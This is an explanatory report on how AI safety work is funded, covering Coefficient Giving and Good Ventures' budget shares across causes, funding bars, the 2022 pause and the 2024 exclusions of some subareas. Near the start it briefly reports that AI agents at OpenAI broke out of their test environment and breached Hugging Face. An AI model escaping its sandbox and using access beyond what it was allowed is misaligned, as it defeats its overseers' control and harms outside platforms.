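# Why some AI safety work goes unfunded: fixed budget shares between causes and funders' exclusions within AI safety

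## Who funds AI safety and what counts as a funding gap

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, either through human misuse or by acting against human intentions. It includes technical research on how to train, test and monitor AI models, research on law and policy, political advocacy, and training people to do this work. AI companies and governments fund part of it. Nonprofits and universities that rely on donations do much of the rest, and most of those donations originally come from a few people.

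The usual case for philanthropy in AI safety is that companies earn money by making AI more capable but have no similarly strong incentive to deploy it safely. Cari Tuna, who with her husband gives more to the field than any other donor, made this argument in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. An incident in July 2026 illustrates what donations pay for. AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received a grant of about $36.6 million eight months earlier, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

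### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, through which Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, do most of their giving. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds money but has no full-time staff. It relies on the research of two partner organisations (Good Ventures, *How do we decide what to fund?*). One is GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities. The other is Coefficient Giving, which began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it adopted its current name, a change it linked to its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

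Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures. A Coefficient grantmaker finds or receives a proposal, investigates it and recommends a sum. A legal entity that holds money then awards the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities: the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts), and a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby far more freely than a charity.

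Coefficient's staff choose the grants, and most of the money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. But the couple also help govern the organization. Tuna chairs the boards of the two Coefficient entities that employ most of the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when the couple began funding AI safety in 2015, they trusted colleagues who were closer to the subject, as her own interest then was in global health. Donors who delegate decisions in this way can still rule out some uses of their money. When Coefficient turns a group down, an outsider often cannot tell whether the staff thought the proposal was weak or the donors did not want to fund that kind of work.

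Coefficient Giving also advises other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore still supplied roughly 80% of the total.

### How much money there is, and whose

The best recent estimate of the field's finances is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers thirteen funders. The table here lists the six with the largest expected totals for 2026 and gives a combined total for the other seven.

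| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |
| Sum | about $566M | about $1,850M |

On these numbers Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the money in 2025 and will account for about 54% in 2026.

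These totals are rough. Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of the 2025 grants publicly listed by two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Manifund warns that these lists are updated late; a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 was still missing in November. The totals count some money twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. They exclude AI companies' internal safety spending, government programmes, several smaller or irregular donors, and Nvidia's promise of computing time worth $250 million for British research.

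The 2026 figures are even less certain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had published no list of its AI grants by November. Excluding the foundation raises Coefficient's share to about 62%. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, including $29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Counting his separate gifts would add about two percentage points to the share that depends on the couple. Overall, 54% looks more likely to be too low than too high.

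Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (growing the supply of people and organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The Next Web reported that Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, with about half going to GiveWell's recommended charities. If both billions were paid out within the year, nothing would remain for farm animals or biosecurity. The figures may be hard to reconcile because some of the AI commitments cover several years. A $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for example, covers three years.

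Older estimates of AI safety funding are hard to compare with recent figures because they differ in scope. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), for years a common reference, estimates Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient's own figure for that year is more than two and a half times as large. Part of the difference between the $63.6 million and the $409 million for 2025 therefore comes from a change in what was counted, so the two figures don't show that funding rose more than sixfold in a year.

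Because funding is this concentrated, a group that Coefficient turns down has a harder time replacing the money than it would in a field with twenty donors of similar size. The other twelve funders in Manifund's table together gave less than half of what Coefficient gave in 2025, and several of them take no applications. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025) also estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding, and reported that it had recently stopped funding several categories of work. Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, noted that even organisations in good standing with Good Ventures often got 80% of their funding from it.

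### Funding bar, marginal value and funding gap

People in the field use three terms when they argue about underfunding. A funder's *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. *Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar given to a particular use. A *funding gap* is the money that work above a stated funding bar could use well but that no donor provides.

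Suppose a donor has $3 million and four proposals, and can score each one by the good it would do per dollar. A training course scores 10 and needs $1 million. A research team scores 8 and needs $2 million. An auditing group scores 6 and a conference scores 3, and each needs $1 million. The donor funds the course and the research team, so the bar, or lowest score funded, is 8. Another dollar would go to the auditors, so its marginal value is 6. If the bar were 5, the auditors' unfunded $1 million would count as a funding gap, provided nobody else paid it, but the conference's would not. If the bar were 7, there would be no gap. A claim that AI safety has a funding gap of a certain size therefore means little unless it specifies the bar.

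Real scores are guesses, and they fall as an organisation grows, because its fifth million usually does less good than its first. Coefficient, the largest funder, still uses this logic. Berger's letter describes its traditional method as an attempt to equalise marginal returns, which means that if a dollar does more good in one area than in another, money should move there until the difference disappears. Berger also concedes that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Worldviews here are sets of moral and empirical assumptions, and Coefficient divides its money among several of them instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

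Coefficient Giving itself suggests that some work meets Good Ventures' standard for funding but doesn't get its money. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* states that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, in part because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. The multiple deserves some caution because it comes from an appeal for donors. Part of it may also come from matching. Coefficient Giving explains that many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can release roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Still, even a multiple of 2 would be hard to explain if Good Ventures simply funded the most cost-effective work first until its money ran out.

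### Shortfalls that are not funding gaps

Most proposals fail in any grant round, so a large number of rejections is poor evidence of a funding gap. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a small programme housed under Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the programme funded 33. Of the 548 applicants it didn't fund, the reviewers judged only about 58 worth funding, assuming that all 33 winners came from the endorsed group. The true gap could be smaller still, because Lightcone Commons, a newer grant programme, imports applications from grantmaking.ai and may have funded some of them.

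An organisation's wish for more money is harder to interpret. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year because there weren't enough staff to investigate grants. This puzzled a commenter who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The commenter replied that five well-known groups could each use another $10 million right away, and that the fund's part-time evaluators move millions after a month or two of work.

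Muehlhauser's answer usefully separates several cases. Some groups are deliberately looking for other donors. Some could do good with more money, but not enough good per dollar to clear Coefficient's bar. Others have only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months, or they are waiting in its queue for a renewal or an expansion. Sometimes the information about a group's funding is out of date because a large grant has already gone through. A group below the bar has no funding gap in the sense used here. A group in the queue may well have one, but neither a bigger budget nor a more permissive donor would help, because it is waiting for staff to review it. On the comparison with part-time evaluators, Muehlhauser pointed out that his team spends much of its time working out which organisations ought to exist and finding people to found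 them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said that staff time was its main constraint and that it expected to keep declining many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. A good proposal going unfunded in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the money had run out.

A field can also stay small because too few people are available to work in it. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to run them, and a project with nobody to run it can't use a grant. But early grants can help train or recruit the people who use later ones. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By Berger's account, it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and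 admits 4–7% of applicants. Berger adds that many of Coefficient's best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder, and that these grants turned out to be far above its funding bar. A shortage of people today may therefore result from a lack of funding five years ago, though this is hard to show in any particular case.

In the remaining cases, people were ready to do work that someone competent judged to be above the bar, but no donor paid for it. Suppose that in the small example, the training course, which is the best of the four proposals, comes from a group that the donor will not support. The $3 million now goes to the research team and the auditors. If the donor had another million, it would go to the conference or stay in the bank, and the course would still get nothing. To the people running the course, this looks the same as a shortage of money. Todd estimated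 that the categories Good Ventures had dropped faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, but a shortage of money can also raise a bar. For each gap observed in AI safety, the question is therefore whether a larger AI safety budget would have closed it, or only a change in what the funder was willing to support.

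## How fixed shares between causes limit AI safety spending

A funder can leave good AI safety work unfunded because it has reserved the money for other causes. A *cross-cause cap* is a limit of this kind, fixed in advance by a share or a budget. Coefficient Giving might have such a cap because it divides its money among several worldviews, which it calls *worldview diversification*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, explained the reasons for this policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) and sketched a method in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018).

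### From capital to a funding bar

Karnofsky's method first divides the donors' capital, meaning all the money they have available to give away over the coming decades, into buckets. The *longtermist* bucket funds whatever most improves civilisation's prospects over the very long run. A second funds whatever most helps people within roughly the next 50 years, and a third does the same but also counts animals. AI safety is in the longtermist bucket with other global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. Each bucket has its own standard for a good grant and its own test for whether to spend now or save.

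A share of capital turns into a yearly budget once the funder decides how long the money should last. If the capital is K, the bucket's share is s, investments earn a real return r, and the money should last T years, then the level yearly budget is

B = s × K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5% return, the factor that multiplies s × K is about 8% for spending over 20 years and 5.5% for 50. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) gives these rates. A funder with $10 billion that allocates 40% to a bucket and wants to spend it all in 20 years can therefore spend about $320 million a year from that bucket, or about $400 million if the share is 50%.

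Programme staff then rank the proposals in their area and fund down the list until the money runs out, and that point sets the funding bar. A bigger share lets them fund more of the list, which lowers the bar. A cap is *binding* only if the funder would have given more without it. If staff run out of proposals they like, or of time to investigate them, before they run out of money, the cap has no effect.

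Nobody in this system routinely compares an AI safety grant with a malaria grant. Specialists in one field usually know little about the other, so Open Philanthropy thought in 2018 that comparing every grant with every other cause was impractical. It preferred to judge each cause as a whole, give it a fairly stable yearly budget and leave most grant decisions to the specialists. It also intended to spread large budget changes, especially cuts, over several years. Stable budgets let staff plan, but they adjust slowly, which is a drawback for a cause that changes as fast as AI.

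### Reasons for dividing the money

Karnofsky's case for diversifying applies only if the funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and extra money for any one of them would soon do much less good. Karnofsky roughly estimated that, at the relevant margin, giving ten times as much might accomplish only twice as much. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* repeats this estimate.

A funder weighing ten worldviews could split its budget equally among them or spend it all on the best one. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine, and ten times as much money does only twice as much good, then spending everything on the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10 units. Splitting the budget equally does more good, at 5 + 9 = 14 units.

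By the same arithmetic, if the best worldview is k times as good as each of the others, concentrating yields 2k and spreading yields k + 9, so the argument for spreading fails once k is above 9. Karnofsky accepted the general point that a worldview better by orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

An even split isn't the best one either. Suppose the ten-for-two rule held at every scale, which is more than Karnofsky claimed. The good done would then grow as money to the power 0.30, and equal marginal returns would require shares in proportion to k to the power 1.43. When k is 5, that comes to 10, so the best worldview should get 10/19 of the money, or 53%, for a total of about 15.7 units. Diminishing returns are therefore a poor argument for fixed shares, because the split they favour is unequal and changes whenever k does.

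A better argument for fixed shares is that k may not exist. In Karnofsky's 2018 example, a donor gives a 10% chance to the view that a chicken counts for at least 1% as much as a human, and 90% to the view that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a human on average, and because hens are so cheap to help, much of the money goes to hens. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to people. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit. Karnofsky saw a similar problem in comparing people alive today with future generations who may never exist. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the approach, still treats this as the most compelling argument.

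If there is no common unit, a funder can treat the worldviews as people with different aims who have to share. Karnofsky imagined these people agreeing on rules before knowing which of them would be rich. Each would probably accept that whoever became rich must fund the others' best causes up to the point of diminishing returns. Under the ten-for-two rule, the rich person would achieve half as much as they could have, while the others would gain a great deal.

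The 2018 version adds conditional deals, so fairness in this sense calls for shares that change with events. The longtermist and near-termist sides might agree that the longtermist bucket gets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rises above some level, and less if it falls below another. Karnofsky expected longtermist causes to gain from such deals, because the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk looked unusually good and few other philanthropists were funding them.

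There are also practical reasons to fund several causes. A funder with staff in many causes can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best, and it can advise donors whose convictions differ from its own. It can also judge its own record better, because a funder that backs only long shots may never see a success, however well it reasons. Karnofsky also wanted about 10% of capital to go to "straightforward charity", giving that plainly helps people in need without speculative reasoning. Tuna and Moskovitz shared this intuition.

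### What fixed shares give up

The main objection to fixed shares is that they make a funder pass over better uses of its money by design. Karnofsky's own figures from 2016 illustrate this. GiveWell's top charity could then prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. Someone who values the two years equally should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good, and someone who values the human year 100 times as much should still think them 100 times as good. Someone who gives hens no weight should think the campaigns worthless. Hardly any set of values makes the two options equally good, so a funder that pays for both is almost certainly wasting much of its money by any one consistent standard.

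Coefficient Giving concedes this, but replies that there is no neutral way to choose the standard, and that committing entirely to one would take a judgement it can't make with confidence. It also admits that many philosophers would dispute its premise that moral views can't be compared on a single scale.

The reply works reasonably well against someone who wants AI safety to get everything. It is weaker against the more modest complaint that a fixed share doesn't adjust when funding opportunities change. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the next decade or so, and that spending much more would bring sharply diminishing returns. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety and went looking for more. A share based on the 2016 guess would have been far too small by then, even by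 the longtermist bucket's own standard, and seeing this doesn't require comparing moral views.

More than one worldview can also support AI safety work. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth its cost for people already alive. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because it did not regard AI and biological risks as only long-term issues. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, a budget reserved for helping people now could fund some AI safety work by its own criteria, and the lack of a common measure between worldviews is no reason to prevent that.

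Karnofsky also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle that a funder should accept a modest loss by the standards of one plausible worldview to do an extraordinary amount of good by the standards of another. In his example, a funder devoted to hens would pass up a chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, about a thousand times the usual return. The principle mainly protects near-term causes from being crowded out, but it could equally justify moving money into AI safety at an unusually important moment.

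### What the published shares were

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of available capital for longtermist causes, about 10% for straightforward charity, and at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work. Karnofsky presented these figures as tentative, and Good Ventures' funders kept the final decision.

The 50% was a minimum, and besides AI it covered biosecurity, peace between major powers, better government decisions and support for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources). The 10% for global health most clearly became a yearly sum. Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* starts from that share and arrives at $64 million. A guaranteed minimum for one cause limits what is left for the others, but 10% for global health leaves plenty of room for AI safety.

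By the end of 2022, about 30% of all the funding that Open Philanthropy had allocated had gone to longtermist grants, well short of the intended 50%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 50% referred to capital that the donors would spend over decades, and some of a cause's share can be saved in the early years. Still, a fixed share isn't what limits a cause's funding if the cause has used less than that share.

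The table shows yearly spending alongside the budgets and shares that the organisation had published. The dollar figures come from Coefficient Giving and start in 2024. For earlier years, the table gives growth rates from *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), which cover all catastrophic risks together.

| Year | AI safety grants | Catastrophic-risk grants | Published budget or share |
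|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | not separated | grew more than sevenfold | at least 50% of capital for longtermist causes (tentative, from 2018) |
| 2023 | not separated | little growth | 30–50% of funds for longtermist causes (planning assumption) |
| 2024 | $168M | $198M for AI and biosecurity | aim to double catastrophic-risk spending over a few years, if enough grants clear the bar |
| 2025 | $351M | $416M for AI and biosecurity | same aim |
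| 2026 | over $1,000M expected | over $1,150M for AI and biosecurity | no share; larger budgets for nearly every fund |

The AI column covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It may leave out some policy grants, which would help explain why the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts roughly $400 million for 2025. The biosecurity part of the 2026 figure covers the year only to about September.

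None of the published shares applied to AI safety alone, and they look more like forecasts and planning aids than rules. Coefficient now names four worldviews, including one centred on scientific and technological progress. It says it has no precise formula for balancing them, and it weighs each by how credible it seems overall.

### The pause of 2022 and the funding bar of 2023

Funding was tightest after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse also brought down the FTX Future Fund, through which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth while it worked out how far to raise its bar for grants. It expected more applicants because the Future Fund's grantees now needed another donor. The field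 was already growing, and Open Philanthropy's own capital had fallen, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost value. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants during the pause, which ended around the turn of the year.

Global health grants did not change immediately. The Future Fund had concentrated on catastrophic risks, so the grantees it stranded were in that area. The steady global health grants therefore don't show that longtermist causes alone absorbed a loss shared by every cause.

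To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some grants from FTX-linked funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, so that its first million dollars could rank above its second. Separately, they calculated how much yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years, on the cautious assumption that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of all funds. Then they divided the ranked list into tiers and chose a cut-off, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition". Grants in the top four tiers would get money, while those in the fifth would get it only under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

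About 40% of the organisation's longtermist grant money from those 18 months would have passed outright, and another 30% conditionally. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55% would have passed, which implies that nearly half of the money went to work the same funder would now turn down.

This is the clearest sign of a binding cap, because an assumed share went directly into the calculation that set the bar. If the planners had assumed 60% instead of 40%, the sustainable budget would have been 50% larger, and some of the rejected work might have passed. But at the chosen bar, spending could still roughly double before it would exhaust the capital within about 20 years. A grant that just missed the bar in 2023 was therefore rejected mainly to save money for longtermist grants that staff expected to find later, not directly to fund malaria nets. A larger share would have increased that reserve,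 so the cap did limit spending somewhat, though less than the rejections alone would suggest.

### A smaller total or a smaller share

A bucket's budget is its share multiplied by the total, so it can shrink even if the funder's view of the cause hasn't changed. Berger reported that available assets fell by roughly half during 2022 and had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024, leaving them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. At the low point, a fixed share would have provided about half as much money as before. With assets down 25%, a bucket needs a share one third larger to keep the same budget, such as 40% (the middle of the range the planners had assumed) instead of 30%.

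The organisation moved money towards catastrophic risks while it was poorer. It had roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of global health and wellbeing grants, and it cut its yearly support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million. It planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. An internal review, begun at the end of 2022 to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on the split, had favoured this shift.

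One reason was that global health grants tend to cluster near the funding bar, while catastrophic-risk grants vary widely. Suppose health grants score between 9 and 11 and catastrophic-risk grants between 1 and 100. Raising the bar from 10 to 12 would then remove every health grant but few of the catastrophic-risk grants. When money is short, it therefore makes sense to cut mostly health grants, which fixed shares would have prevented.

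FTX's collapse was another reason for the review. The organisation had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. As a rule of thumb, the organisation treats returns as logarithmic, which means that halving the total spent on a cause doubles the value of an additional dollar. The collapse therefore raised the bar for applicants and also strengthened the case for giving their field a larger share.

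The planned increase in spending on catastrophic risks depended on finding enough good grants, because Berger didn't want to accept weaker ones. The number of fundable opportunities had been growing by around 50% a year. If that growth stopped, the organisation would have to lower its standards or move money to another area, and it had not decided which. A funder with this problem expects to run out of good grants before it runs out of money, which is nearly the opposite of being limited by a fixed budget share.

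### Spending since 2024

Spending did not rise quickly at first, which Berger blamed on slow hiring. Between 2019 and 2022, catastrophic-risk grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold while its programme staff had only doubled. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) also judged that technical research had grown too slowly in 2024, and again blamed trouble with hiring, along with disappointment at the results of past grants. Berger does not mention an exhausted budget in either account.

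Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50% from around $670 million in 2024. By rough calculation, AI safety and biosecurity together took about 30% of the total in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, while AI safety alone rose from about 25% to 35%. These aren't exactly Good Ventures' own shares, because other donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and 20% in 2025 and chose their own causes. Even so, a ten-point rise in one year is hard to explain if the share was fixed. Spending outside AI safety and biosecurity also grew, from about $470 million to at least $580 million, so the increase for AI safety did not require a cut in total spending on other causes.

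The total and the pace of spending were more open to debate than the split between causes. In March 2025 Berger said a central question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks. A major consideration was whether staff could quickly find enough cost-effective grants. A year later Good Ventures was eager to speed up, but Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar granted.

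Coefficient's AI safety commitments rose sharply in 2026. It shortened its investigations and changed its approval rules so that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. It expected its AI commitments for the year to be nearly three times those of 2025, and it was also expanding its giving to global health and farm animals. Some of the AI commitments cover several years, which exaggerates the increase. Even so, Coefficient could hardly have expected to nearly triple its AI commitments by changing its procedures if it had already reached a fixed limit.

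Berger's March 2026 letter does not rule out a cap on AI spending. It says Coefficient tries to equalise marginal returns within cause areas but only "sometimes" across them. A grant just below the funding bar for AI could therefore be better than one just above the bar in another cause area, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it is.

Fixed shares can also delay spending while a funder decides how large each share should be. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to lead its work on lead poisoning. It held off because the review of the split between global health and catastrophic risks was unfinished and staff didn't know what budgets would follow. The work got its own budget line six months later, and Berger later considered the delay a mistake. The same review covered AI safety, but the organisation still launched a large hiring round in that area in 2023.

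## How a funder comes to exclude kinds of AI safety work

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work without cutting any cause's budget. A decision like this is an *exclusion*, meaning that the funder will not support a certain subarea (a kind of work within a cause, such as AI policy advocacy) or type of grantee, however good the proposal. The money goes to other work in the same cause.

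### The June 2024 decision

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would keep increasing its giving in its existing areas but by default would not enter new ones in the near term. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so 5% would be about $29 million a year. Ten percent of Open Philanthropy's 2024 commitments to AI safety would be about $17 million.

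These percentages understate how much the decision mattered to the people it affected. They cover only work that Good Ventures was already funding, not work that staff had hoped to start. A subarea that receives a tiny part of the donor's budget can also depend on that donor for most of its income.

Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes in its statement. It said that it had expanded quickly and that its earlier plans had not properly allowed for the time and energy each new cause took from its leaders. They now wanted to pursue fewer strategies, and ones they felt more committed to. Good Ventures added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

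Berger shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post also called *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He gave one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund, research on digital minds, which is the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new area. Berger also expected to set a higher bar for any grant that would take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

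One reader worried that Good Ventures was dropping work on animals to pay for work on AI. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that the farm animal budget was not changing. Money from the abandoned farm animal strategies would go to other farm animal strategies, and some of the abandoned work was on AI. So the decision changed what each budget could fund without changing the split between causes.

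Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, predicted that in a survey, Open Philanthropy's staff would say they expected a huge shift and could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a judgement call.

### From a donor's preference to a rule

In Open Philanthropy's early years, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna. She and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, later left most decisions to the staff. Some months before the June announcement, Berger wrote that the couple were becoming more involved again, so some decisions that staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

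Moskovitz first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time, according to his comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. (He has since deleted his account, so the comments carry no name, but the replies address him as Dustin.) That approach failed because he couldn't predict well enough, when approving grants, which ones he would later regret. He couldn't know every grantee, and he had disagreed with too many results to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement instead. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", and he chose to exclude areas where his own conviction was low and the potential for pain was high.

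Suppose staff propose 20 grants a year in some subarea and the donor would come to regret two of them. He has to study all 20 to find those two, and he may still miss them. Dropping the whole subarea takes almost none of his time and avoids both, but it also stops 18 grants he would have been content with. The broad rule becomes more attractive the less he trusts the staff to spot the grants he would regret.

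Staff have to apply the donor's exclusions, so their understanding of the rule matters as much as what the donor meant. An anonymous commenter who claimed contacts at Open Philanthropy reported that staff had been hearing that the organisation no longer did certain kinds of work, but not that they were free to look for another donor to pay for it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding these areas with a new partner's money. Both accounts could be right if the policy was clearer to the chief executive than to more junior staff. The same commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders were glad to drop these areas. If so, the donor was less solely responsible for the exclusions than the announcement suggested.

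In a podcast interview, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that the criteria tightened further around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said a project's reputational risk then had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This is plausible, since someone with only a few chances to persuade a donor will not use them on awkward cases. But Habryka had lost funding himself, and his hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part and sent a written response.

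A donor's wishes can also change what staff do even when no rule requires it. After the June announcement, Open Philanthropy handed responsibility for funding university effective altruism groups back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that had run the programme before 2022. According to *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*, the move fitted Good Ventures' wish for fewer and less demanding strategies. But Good Ventures had not made the decision and was not leaving the area. Someone who saw only the handover could easily have mistaken it for another exclusion.

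Moskovitz thought his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from his board seat, which he offered to give up. The small number of large donors in the field supported his view, and Open Philanthropy did start looking harder for others. Berger later described 2024 as the year Open Philanthropy finally began to support other funders at scale, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted.

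### What happened to existing grantees

Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it told the public, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a list. Later that year, someone started a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, to compile one from grantees' own accounts. The clearest answers came from animal welfare groups. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80–90% of its money through Open Philanthropy. Its existing grant ran to the end of 2025, and the Navigation Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised to cover the gap through 2026. The fund also stepped in to support Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals.

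Other groups had less success finding new funders. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found a donor for its work on insects but not for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. It also estimated, speculatively, that it had lost significant funding for research on digital minds. It had replaced only some of that funding, with no long-term commitments. The head of Leaf, which works with high-school students, knew of no funder that had replaced Open Philanthropy in that field.

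One forum commenter argued that a large funder owes its grantees a slow exit because its earlier money helped make them dependent on it. When a company lays off hundreds of people at once, they compete for the same few jobs, and US law requires more notice for that reason. Grantees who lose the same donor in the same month are in a similar position. The Shrimp Welfare Project had about 18 months of funding left when the announcement came. That is generous by this standard, but the grantees' accounts don't show whether others had as long.

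### Which exclusions the evidence supports

Todd's January 2025 article gives the most complete list of the kinds of AI safety work that Good Ventures excludes, but he chose the categories himself, and Good Ventures has never published its own list. Open Philanthropy staff confirmed part of his. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as fuzzy and did not answer a reader who asked which kinds he meant.

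On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures had relaxed several limits. It would now support digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case.

The table sorts the alleged exclusions by who has vouched for them.

| Kind of work | Basis for the claim | Status | After October 2025 |
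|---|---|---|---|
| Research on digital minds | Berger's post of June 2024; Moskovitz's comments | Announced | Open |
| Rationalist community institutions | Moskovitz's comments; Todd and Habryka name organisations | Confirmed by the donor in general terms; the list of organisations comes from others | Not mentioned in the update |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser | Confirmed by staff, without details | Wider range considered, case by case |
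| Any policy work even slightly right of centre | Habryka | Reported by critics; staff dispute it | As above |
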